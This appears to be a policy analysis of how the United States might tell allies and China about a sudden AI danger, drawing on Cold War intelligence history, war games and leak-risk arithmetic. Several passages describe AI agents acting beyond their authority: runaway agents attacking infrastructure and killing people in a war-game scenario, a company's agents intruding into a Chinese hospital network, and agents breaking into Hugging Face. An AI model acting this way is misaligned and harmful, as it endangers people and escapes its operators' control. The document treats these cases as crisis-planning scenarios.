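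Out of 100 such situations, 20 involve a hostile plan, and 18 of those produce a meeting. The other 80 are innocent, and 24 of those produce a meeting. Beijing would see 42 meetings, 18 of them involving a hostile plan, so seeing a meeting should raise its estimate of the probability of a hostile plan from 20% to about 43%.

Now suppose the allies meet on AI every month. A meeting still has a 90% chance of happening if there is a hostile plan, but it has an 80% chance if there isn't. Out of 100 cases, Beijing would see 18 hostile meetings and 64 innocent ones, so its suspicion would rise only to about 22%. A monthly meeting would therefore raise less suspicion than a rare one, even if the allies said the same things at both.

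Routine meetings have a small drawback in this model, because a month without a meeting then reassures Beijing less. Such a month lowers Beijing's suspicion to about 3% when allies meet only in emergencies, but only to about 11% when they usually meet anyway.

Beijing's conclusion depends heavily on its initial suspicion. If it already thinks a hostile plan is as likely as not, the emergency meeting raises that estimate to 75%, and the routine one to about 53%.

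A rival can also count the same evidence twice. An emergency meeting leads to cancelled holidays and late nights at the ministries. If Beijing treats the meeting and the late nights as independent and equally strong signs, its suspicion rises from 20% to about 69%. That is too high, because the late nights add little evidence once Beijing knows about the meeting. An intelligence service with a long checklist could easily make this mistake.

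### What Soviet intelligence watched for

The Soviet Union kept such a checklist in the 1980s. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), an American research institute. The programme that followed was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

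In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent station chiefs abroad a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. They were to find out where leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held, and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. They also had to watch the people and places involved in nuclear decisions and report at least once a fortnight. Headquarters expected an attack to come in great secrecy, perhaps under the guise of manoeuvres. Unredacted (2014), the institute's blog, notes that the published Russian facsimile covers only the first page, so the rest of the text comes from an English translation.

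A later KGB document lists allied consultations explicitly. The Wilson Center's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) is a translation of a catalogue that the KGB shared with East Germany. One of its five main political tasks was to notice consultations with allies about a nuclear attack. The signs included:

- extraordinary consultations between American leaders and NATO states;
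- unexpected appearances by American leaders in allied capitals without any announcement in the press;
- unplanned visits to Washington by leading allied politicians;
- intensive exchanges between allied governments through additional channels;
- the simultaneous return of American ambassadors from NATO capitals for consultations.

By this standard, Kennedy's October 1962 meeting with the British ambassador, whom he asked to come to the White House unseen, would have been a warning sign. So would many of Washington's actions in the Monday scenario if it called close allies first. The catalogue also lists special National Security Council meetings, evening work in government offices and an unusually full White House car park, and one urgent decision could produce all of these at once.

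The catalogue's wording is consistent with the arithmetic, because the KGB was looking for "extraordinary", "unplanned" and "unexpected" contacts. A scheduled, publicly announced meeting would have matched fewer of its signs. But the catalogue dates from 1984, so it doesn't prove that Soviet officers were using the same list in 1983. It also records only what the KGB told people to look for, which is weaker evidence than a case in which a consultation frightened Soviet leaders.

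### The dispute over Able Archer 83

The best candidate for such a case is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983. Officers at command posts rehearsed the decision to use nuclear weapons in an imaginary war that began with a Soviet invasion. The exercise came at a bad time, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

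The exercise was annual, but the National Security Archive (2013) identified at least four new features in the 1983 version. One was a new procedure for releasing nuclear weapons, which included consultations with cells in Washington and London. According to Unredacted, this and the other changes matched Soviet indicators of attack preparations on British territory. NATO was therefore simulating the kind of consultation that the KGB later put in its catalogue.

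In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advised the White House on intelligence, reviewed the 1983 war scare. It read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and concluded that Washington might inadvertently have put relations on a "hair trigger". Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the board's report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a twelve-year effort to get it released.

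Its main evidence was military. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence flights, far more than during earlier exercises, and suspended almost all other flying from 4 to 10 November. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. In East Germany, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions were ordered to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, estimated that the order could have covered at least 108 aircraft. He saw some of the Soviet activity at the time and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

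Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), draws on archives across the former Soviet bloc to argue that the danger is largely a myth. In his account, RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. The KGB hoped to analyse the indicators by computer, but officials were still arguing about which to include and didn't settle the final list of 292 until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about the programme had yet to be made.

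Miles also finds that Warsaw Pact officers understood what they were watching. An East German report laid out the scenario beforehand and stated that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. The Czechoslovak report on the exercise identified high-level consultation about nuclear weapons as one of the things NATO was practising. An East German spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, saw no sign of preparations for war. The Soviet Politburo met on 15 and 24 November, and neither meeting dealt with the exercise. Miles traces most of the dramatic version to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain.

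Both sides cite General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces. The National Security Archive cites his account that his and other nuclear units went on combat alert during the exercise, while Miles quotes him as saying that Soviet commanders knew it was an exercise. Both statements can be true, since an army may raise its readiness as a precaution without expecting an attack.

Miles's strongest evidence from Soviet behaviour is that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. A general who feared an attack would hardly have relaxed then. But according to the 1990 review, ordinary flights were suspended until the 10th, so the alert may not have ended as cleanly as he suggests. An editorial note in the official history of American foreign policy, posted by the National Security Archive, takes a middle position. It says the Soviet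 military "unquestionably" reacted differently than to earlier exercises, but finds it unclear whether anyone in Moscow believed an attack was coming.

Miles seems closer to the truth about the top leadership, since the 1990 review had to infer Soviet beliefs mostly from Western intelligence. The review's account of the alert itself is harder to dismiss. Some Soviet leaders were also plainly uneasy about exercises in general. On 19 November the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming harder to distinguish from a real deployment. His warning was partly propaganda, and a CIA study (1997) found that the Kremlin used the war scare for political purposes at home. But a Soviet military journal repeated the warning for its professional readers three months later.

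Neither reading isolates the effect of consultation. If Soviet officers were frightened, the cause could have been the troop flights or the aircraft practising with dummy warheads rather than the simulated calls to London. Most of the East German and KGB files on RYAN released so far don't deal with Able Archer, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

The episode does show an ally helping Washington understand its rival. Britain passed on what Gordievsky said about Soviet fears, but some American officials suspected London of using the story to make Ronald Reagan soften his language. The State Department later had an intelligence estimate rewritten for other NATO members. The new version left out Able Archer and the Soviet response, so countries that had taken part in the exercise never learned from the rewritten estimate why anyone had been worried.

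### What China has said and done about allied groups

Beijing regularly describes American alliances as hostile blocs. After the AUKUS announcement in September 2021, the Chinese foreign ministry said the submarine pact gravely damaged regional peace and would intensify an arms race. The Chinese embassy in Washington complained of a Cold War mentality. Five years later, Fu Cong used much the same language at the UN Security Council when he attacked a "clique" in AI.

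China's actions were more measured. It put the submarine deal on the agenda of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board and proposed a text criticising the deal at the agency's general conference in 2022, but withdrew the text for lack of support. It also kept expanding its navy and nuclear forces. That expansion is poor evidence that China was reacting to AUKUS, because researchers had found more than 200 new missile silos under construction in western China in the summer of 2021, before the pact became public.

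China's relations with Australia improved while the pact advanced. China had restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods in 2020. It began lifting those restrictions in 2023, the same year the three partners published their detailed plan for the submarines. A new Australian government with a milder tone probably explains most of the change, but China would have been unlikely to ease the restrictions if it had thought Australia was mobilising against it.

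Chip controls provoked a stronger response. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, then spent months persuading Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar rules. During those talks, Xi Jinping met Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the G20 summit in Bali and urged him not to politicise trade. China thus responded to an allied consultation by lobbying one of the allies, and it might well do so again if the Dutch received a Warning before Beijing did.

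The Dutch government published its rules on 30 June 2023. Three days later China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Beijing cited national security, but many analysts read the move as retaliation. In December 2024 China banned exports of both metals to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its controls again. Both times China mostly complained and lobbied during the talks, and acted only after governments had imposed restrictions.

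Groups that discuss AI without restricting anything have provoked rivals less. In October 2023 Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed the formation of exclusive groups. Two weeks later China attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England and signed its declaration alongside the United States. On the second day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on testing models before release. China did not withdraw its signature, and it continued to attend such meetings.

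China has also begun to organise groups of its own. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. This comes closest to Snyder's spiral, in which one bloc's tightening leads the other to tighten too. But China could just as easily have made the proposal anyway, to gain influence among developing countries.

A recent coincidence offers another small test. Four days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the United States and nine partners announced their supply-chain declaration, which was plainly aimed in large part at China. The meeting still went ahead as planned, and China promised more cooperation on AI. Beijing may have shown its displeasure less openly, for example by putting off the round of AI talks due that month, but nobody has published evidence of this.

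None of these cases involved an emergency. Beijing had months to watch AUKUS and the chip talks develop, and neither threatened to change the balance of power within weeks. A Warning might do so, so China's past patience is only modest reassurance.

### The Geneva talks and the suspicion of a trap

Beijing can also distrust Washington in talks without allies. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. White House and State Department technology officials represented the United States, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised AI risks and the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second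 round before Biden left office.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has described China as treating American proposals on AI as a trap. He helped make those proposals, so he had an interest in blaming their slow progress on Chinese suspicion. But his account is easy to believe, because the United States was asking China to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while trying to deny it the chips needed to build such systems. A Chinese official could reasonably have wondered whether the safety talks were another way to slow China down.

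Despite the suspicion, Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment did not require either side to give up anything it wanted to keep.

This weakens one argument for leaving allies out, which is that Beijing would trust direct American proposals and become suspicious only when it saw allied meetings. Washington went to Beijing alone in 2024 and still met distrust. Moscow's reactions in 1945 suggest something similar, since Soviet resentment grew during months in which Washington offered it nothing. But high initial suspicion makes an emergency meeting more dangerous, as the rise from 50% to 75% in the example shows. An approach through allies could worsen existing suspicion even if it didn't cause it.

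### Making consultation look less like preparation for a conflict

The easiest precaution is to meet often before there is anything to discuss. NATO's Special Consultative Group, which met around each round of the missile talks in the 1980s, is a good model. If British and American testers spoke every Monday about the latest models, a call on the Monday of the Warning would attract little attention. But the meetings would have to remain ordinary, because if the president's national security adviser suddenly joined the weekly call, Beijing would have good reason to notice.

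American officials took a similar precaution in 1983 when, according to Miles, they kept Reagan, Vice-President George H. W. Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer to signal that it was only a rehearsal. Washington could likewise let technical staff check the evidence on Monday and Tuesday and bring in heads of government only for the decision.

A rival may also suspect that routine meetings are cover for mobilisation. The Soviet Union used exercises to prepare its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the KGB's 1983 directive assumed that NATO might do the same. Meeting regularly, even every month, will not entirely remove the suspicions of a rival that thinks this way.

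Announcing the purpose of a meeting helps only if a hostile government would be less likely to say the same thing. If an innocent Washington would publish a reassuring agenda 80% of the time and a hostile one 60% of the time, the announcement lowers Beijing's suspicion after an emergency meeting from 43% to 36%. Also pausing the company's next training run, in a way Beijing could verify, would send a much stronger signal. If an innocent government would do this 80% of the time and a hostile one 20% of the time, suspicion would fall further, from 36% to about 12%, which is lower than before the meeting. These figures are also illustrative, and the pause would be hard to verify.

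How rivals read a consultation also depends on what the allies discuss. Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defensive measures look different from offensive ones. A meeting about searching hospital networks for runaway AI agents is fairly easy to recognise as defensive, especially if the allies publish the technical guidance afterwards. If the meeting also considers cutting off China's chip supply, a leaked agenda would confirm Beijing's worst interpretation. Washington would do better to discuss the two subjects separately, although an ally such as the Netherlands will want to know early whether it will be asked to impose export controls.

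A short notice interval leaves less time for a leak. If Beijing has a 10% chance of discovering the consultation each day, it has about a 34% chance over four days. Beijing is also likely to think worse of a meeting it uncovers than of one Washington tells it about, because secrecy is itself a sign that would have been in the KGB's catalogue. But a one-day interval gives London hardly any time to check the company's results, which was the main reason for calling London first. Regular contact beforehand eases this problem too, since British testers who already know the company's systems would need fewer days.

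## How much time is there, and how would each order work in practice?

How long Washington can safely wait before telling Beijing depends on how close the danger is. Officials would have to estimate that from the same incomplete company data that the Warning is based on. War games give some idea of how people reason when they don't know how much time they have.

### How players reasoned in war games

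RAND has run "Day After AGI" exercises in which 10 to 16 people typically spend two hours playing the president's senior security advisers. They recommend a response to a crisis, then reconsider it when the crisis worsens. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions on nine scenarios around the time the first results came out in October 2025, and said the aim was to prepare for such crises rather than predict them.

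The scenario closest to a Warning is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) draws on six runs of it. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back Chinese work. Those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

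The players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. In a real case, the officials most convinced that time was short might therefore be the least willing to tell Beijing anything.

Players were much more willing to work with China against runaway AI agents. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which had four runs and 50 players, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones and utilities and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading worldwide. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that players wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks if AI agents were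 responsible, but if China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. They thought doing both would be very difficult.

Once players knew that AI agents were to blame, those in all four runs called cooperation with China vital and wished they already had a back channel to Beijing. They also wanted plans for reaching other governments quickly. Smith and colleagues do not record whom the players would have called first. But the players distrusted Beijing, and asked for ways to deter China and others from exploiting the chaos. A call for help would show Beijing how badly the attack had hurt the United States.

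The Cyber Surprise scenario puts Americans in roughly the position Beijing would be in after a Warning. American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system that repairs software weaknesses very quickly, and the United States starts losing its secret access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan, and players can't tell whether China, an AI system outside China's control or somebody else is responsible. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that many players in the six sessions wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. If Chinese officials reasoned similarly, they might respond to an American speed-up with sabotage or theft. They could do so whether they discovered the speed-up themselves or Washington told them about it, but Washington could make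 an offer at the same time only if it told them.

Viral Uplift had more players, 119 over ten sessions, but is less useful here. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The summary, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), lists better biological surveillance as the players' highest priority and mentions no choice about telling allies or China.

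European officials have argued more directly about whom to tell. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and the problem became harder to control when an equally capable model was available for anyone to download. The officials debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only within small, trusted groups of countries or more broadly, even with possible adversaries, and found international negotiations too slow for the crisis.

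Weak evidence can also slow allied consultation. In a cyber war game described by The Republic of Agora (2025), some players wanted to respond at once to an attack they suspected Moscow had launched. Others asked how they could justify retaliation to allies without proof.

None of these accounts describes players deciding to reveal an American AI capability to another government, which is the hardest part of sending a Warning. The players in the four RAND scenarios took American roles, so the results show how they reason about China, not what China would do. Two hours of play without preparation can't reproduce a week of pressure from allies and companies. RAND's newer game, Breakwater, is about when the United States or China might attack the other's AI programme to slow it down, but *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) offers only initial observations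 and hypotheses.

### What a longer notice interval costs

Each government told early gives Beijing another chance to learn of the Warning. Suppose each informed government has a 1% chance per day of letting Beijing find out. If $n$ governments know for $d$ days before Washington tells Beijing, the chance that Beijing finds out early is $1 - 0.99^{nd}$.

| Governments told early | Days before Beijing hears | Chance of early discovery |
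|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% |
| 31 | 1 | 27% |
| 31 | 3 | 61% |
| 31 | 7 | 89% |

The second row is the Monday scenario with London and Canberra, and 31 is the number of NATO members other than the United States. In this formula, telling twice as many governments reduces secrecy as much as waiting twice as long.

The 1% figure is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. At 0.1% a day, telling 31 governments three days early gives a 9% chance of discovery. At 5% a day, telling four governments one day early gives a 19% chance.

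The formula also simplifies by treating every government and every day as independent. If Beijing had a spy at NATO headquarters, as East Germany did in 1983, it could learn of the Warning within hours of the first Council briefing, and waiting three days would be hardly worse than waiting one. The risk also depends on who knows in each capital. Two British testers and a prime minister are less likely to leak than an ambassador who has to ask four ministries for instructions.

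Washington and the company can leak as well. If together they have a 5% chance per day of leaking the secret, Beijing has a 19% chance of finding out over four days even if no ally knows. Telling London and Canberra raises that to 25%. Only the extra six percentage points count against consulting them, and that seems a small risk to take for an independent check of the evidence.

### An acceleration that takes months

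Suppose the company's results suggest that its AI systems will reach a dangerous level in about nine months. Washington could then give British and Australian experts a week with the company's records, at a 13% risk of early discovery. A week should be long enough to find a basic mistake in the measurements, and Washington could still tell Beijing with more than eight months left.

There would also be time to consult the wider coalition properly, even if that took six weeks, as the run-up to NATO's briefing on Ukraine did in 2021. But if 31 governments knew for that long, Beijing would almost certainly find out, so a president who wanted a coalition position before approaching Beijing would have to plan for a leak. He could instead send Beijing a short notice in the first week while the allies kept negotiating, but then he would no longer be briefing the coalition before the rival.

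Simultaneous notice is less risky when there are months to correct an error. If Washington tells everyone that research has sped up threefold and British experts later find that the true figure is 1.5 times, Washington can send a correction long before the danger arrives. But Chinese laboratories would also have those months to copy whatever they learned from the notice.

Approaching Beijing directly benefits most from extra time, because an agreement would need verification. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety centre Constellation, argues that the United States and China should begin with a narrow deal in which each is open about its AI progress and lets the other verify what its large data centres are doing. He wants planning to start early because the world has more chips to track every year and China is making more of its own. But American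 and Chinese officials could hardly negotiate for months without allies such as Japan noticing, so the allies would need to be told early even if Beijing was told first.

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress might keep speeding up, in which case an estimate of nine months could also shrink quickly. Washington would be wise to set a date for acting even if the allies still disagreed, and to bring it forward if the measurements got worse.

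### A few weeks from a dangerous threshold

Suppose that in three weeks the company's staff will no longer be able to check what its AI systems are doing. London could help most by testing that deadline. If British experts concluded that the company had three months, the president could stop rushing. Telling two allies first would take perhaps two days, with a 4% chance of early discovery, and Beijing would then be told with 19 days left.

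Washington could brief 31 allies in three days, but most would have no time to form a view, so they would be notified rather than consulted. There would also be a 61% risk that Beijing heard the news from someone else before Washington told it. A six-week consultation like the one in 2021 would finish three weeks after the threshold is reached.

Simultaneous notice could go out within a day or two if officials agreed on the text quickly. The players in Two Moonshots suggest they might not. Some advisers would want to tell Beijing to slow both countries down, and others would see the three weeks as a chance to pull further ahead. An error in the notice would also be more dangerous than in the slower case, because Beijing might act on it before a correction arrived.

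Calling Beijing directly would be about as fast, and it would leave nearly the whole three weeks to discuss a pause. To verify a pause, Marsh proposes equipment that would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. He expects fitting and checking it to take a few thousand trained people, which nobody could organise in three weeks. The two governments would have to rely on something cruder, such as shutting down the largest training sites and letting inspectors confirm it. If the American offer included limits on chip exports, Washington would also need to call the Dutch and Japanese governments in the same week.

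### AI agents already on Chinese networks

A live intrusion leaves hours. Suppose that at 8 a.m. on the Wednesday of the scenario, the company discovers its AI agents in the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The US-China incident channel is working, and nobody yet knows what else the agents have reached. Washington could approach Beijing directly on this timetable:

| Hour | Washington | Beijing | Action |
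|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wed, 8 a.m. | Wed, 9 p.m. | The company traces the intrusion to its own agents and calls the US government. |
| 1 | 9 a.m. | 10 p.m. | The company cuts off the agents' computing power and saves their logs. Officials confirm that no US agency ordered the intrusion. |
| 2 | 10 a.m. | 11 p.m. | Washington sends Beijing a first notice through the channel and repeats it by telephone. |
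| 3 | 11 a.m. | Midnight | London and Canberra get the same notice, and British testers start on the logs. |
| 4 | Noon | Thu, 1 a.m. | Other allies get the notice, along with any other country whose networks appear in the logs. |
| 5 | 1 p.m. | 2 a.m. | American and Chinese technicians compare what they can see and whether the agents are still active. |
| 6 | 2 p.m. | 3 a.m. | A second notice corrects the first and lists newly affected systems. |
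| 8 | 4 p.m. | 5 a.m. | The heads of the two countries' AI delegations speak and discuss how to avoid retaliation. |
| 12 | 8 p.m. | 9 a.m. | Washington sends a third notice and publishes a short statement. |
| 24 | Thu, 8 a.m. | Thu, 9 p.m. | The president decides what else Beijing needs to know, including whether to mention the speed-up in research. |

The first notice should state which systems the agents entered and when, how to recognise and block them, and what Washington doesn't yet know. It should also say that no US agency ordered the intrusion and give the phone number of an engineer who can answer questions. Chinese officials may not believe the denial, but if they find the intrusion before Washington calls, they will have to guess whether the United States is attacking them. The American players who faced that question in Robot Insurgency considered war.

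Deciding what the notice should say about software flaws would be hard. The agents that broke into Hugging Face combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws, according to *Red Kraken*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. If the agents in Chengdu had used such a flaw, the hospital would need to know about it to keep them out, but Chinese hackers could use the same information against American and allied networks that had not yet fixed it. Washington could immediately send the signs of an intrusion and the addresses to block, then describe the flaw as soon as the software's maker had a fix ready. A delay of a few hours would be defensible, but one of weeks would leave Chinese patients exposed for the sake of American security.

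The channel might not be safe. Players in one Robot Insurgency session pointed out that agents spreading worldwide would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network. A diplomat could instead take a paper copy to the Chinese embassy in Washington, much as Dean Rusk handed Kennedy's speech to Anatoly Dobrynin in 1962.

Washington may also start late. If the company took as long to notice as OpenAI did in Australia, the agents in Chengdu would have been active for weeks, so the two hours before the first notice would matter little. Beijing might already have found the agents.

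Consulting close allies first would gain little in this case. British officials could perhaps read the draft in the second hour, but giving them a full day for checks would leave the hospital undefended. Briefing a coalition before calling Beijing would take even longer. Notifying everyone at once would work almost as well as a direct call, provided that officials didn't hold back the message to Beijing while they looked up forty other contacts.

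### The four orders compared

The percentages below use the assumed 1% daily risk per government.

| Order | Acceleration over months | Weeks from a dangerous threshold | AI agents on Chinese networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies first | A week for checks, with a 13% risk of early discovery for two allies | Two days to test the deadline, with a 4% risk | An hour at most, to read the draft |
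| Wider coalition before the rival | Time for real consultation, but Beijing would almost certainly find out | Notification only, with a 61% risk after three days | Too slow |
| Simultaneous notice | No early warning to allies, but time to correct mistakes | Fast if the text is ready, but mistakes are harder to undo | Works if the message to Beijing doesn't wait for the others |
| Rival directly | Time to negotiate a deal that both sides can verify, though allies would probably notice the talks | Fast, but allied help with chip controls may come late | Best fit, with allies hearing an hour or two later |

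The comparison assumes officials know which case they are in, but they could be wrong. The players in Robot Insurgency spent the first half of each session unsure whether they faced China or runaway AI agents. A slow acceleration could turn into a live intrusion overnight, and Washington would then have to call Beijing even if London was halfway through its checks.

### Preparations that save time

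Three preparations would make all four orders faster. The simplest is a text agreed in advance, with blanks for the systems affected, the evidence, the level of confidence and the decision the president is considering. If that cut a coalition briefing from three days to one, the risk of early discovery would fall from 61% to 27%.

The second is a list of people in each capital who can receive a message at any hour and know whom to wake. Without one, an American official using the incident channel might reach a Chinese counterpart with no authority to act. Regular drills would reveal such gaps and show how long it takes to reach forty governments, which would help Washington judge whether simultaneous notice is practical.

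Standing meetings would save time and look less suspicious than sudden ones. If British testers already had permission to see the company's records, they might need one day instead of four, which would cut the risk in the Monday scenario from 8% to 2%. Regular talks with China would also save time, because neither side would have to spend the first call explaining what it meant by "AI agent" or "training run".

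Governments would also save time by agreeing beforehand on thresholds for starting these plans. The European officials in the exercises described by Shamir and colleagues had none and spent time debating what kind of event they were facing. CNAS recommends tracking both the resources that go into AGI and the performance of the most advanced models, and officials could base thresholds on those measurements. A government could decide, for example, to call London within a day if a company's rate of progress doubled in three months. The exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but setting one would stop officials from waiting week after week for better proof.

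Washington and Beijing might need to check that a training run had stopped within days of the first call, and none of this would help them do it. Marsh suggests that the United States use its intelligence agencies to start a registry of the world's advanced AI chips now. Large data centres run hot and are hard to hide, so he thinks the United States could identify a high proportion of the world's AI computing power without Chinese help.
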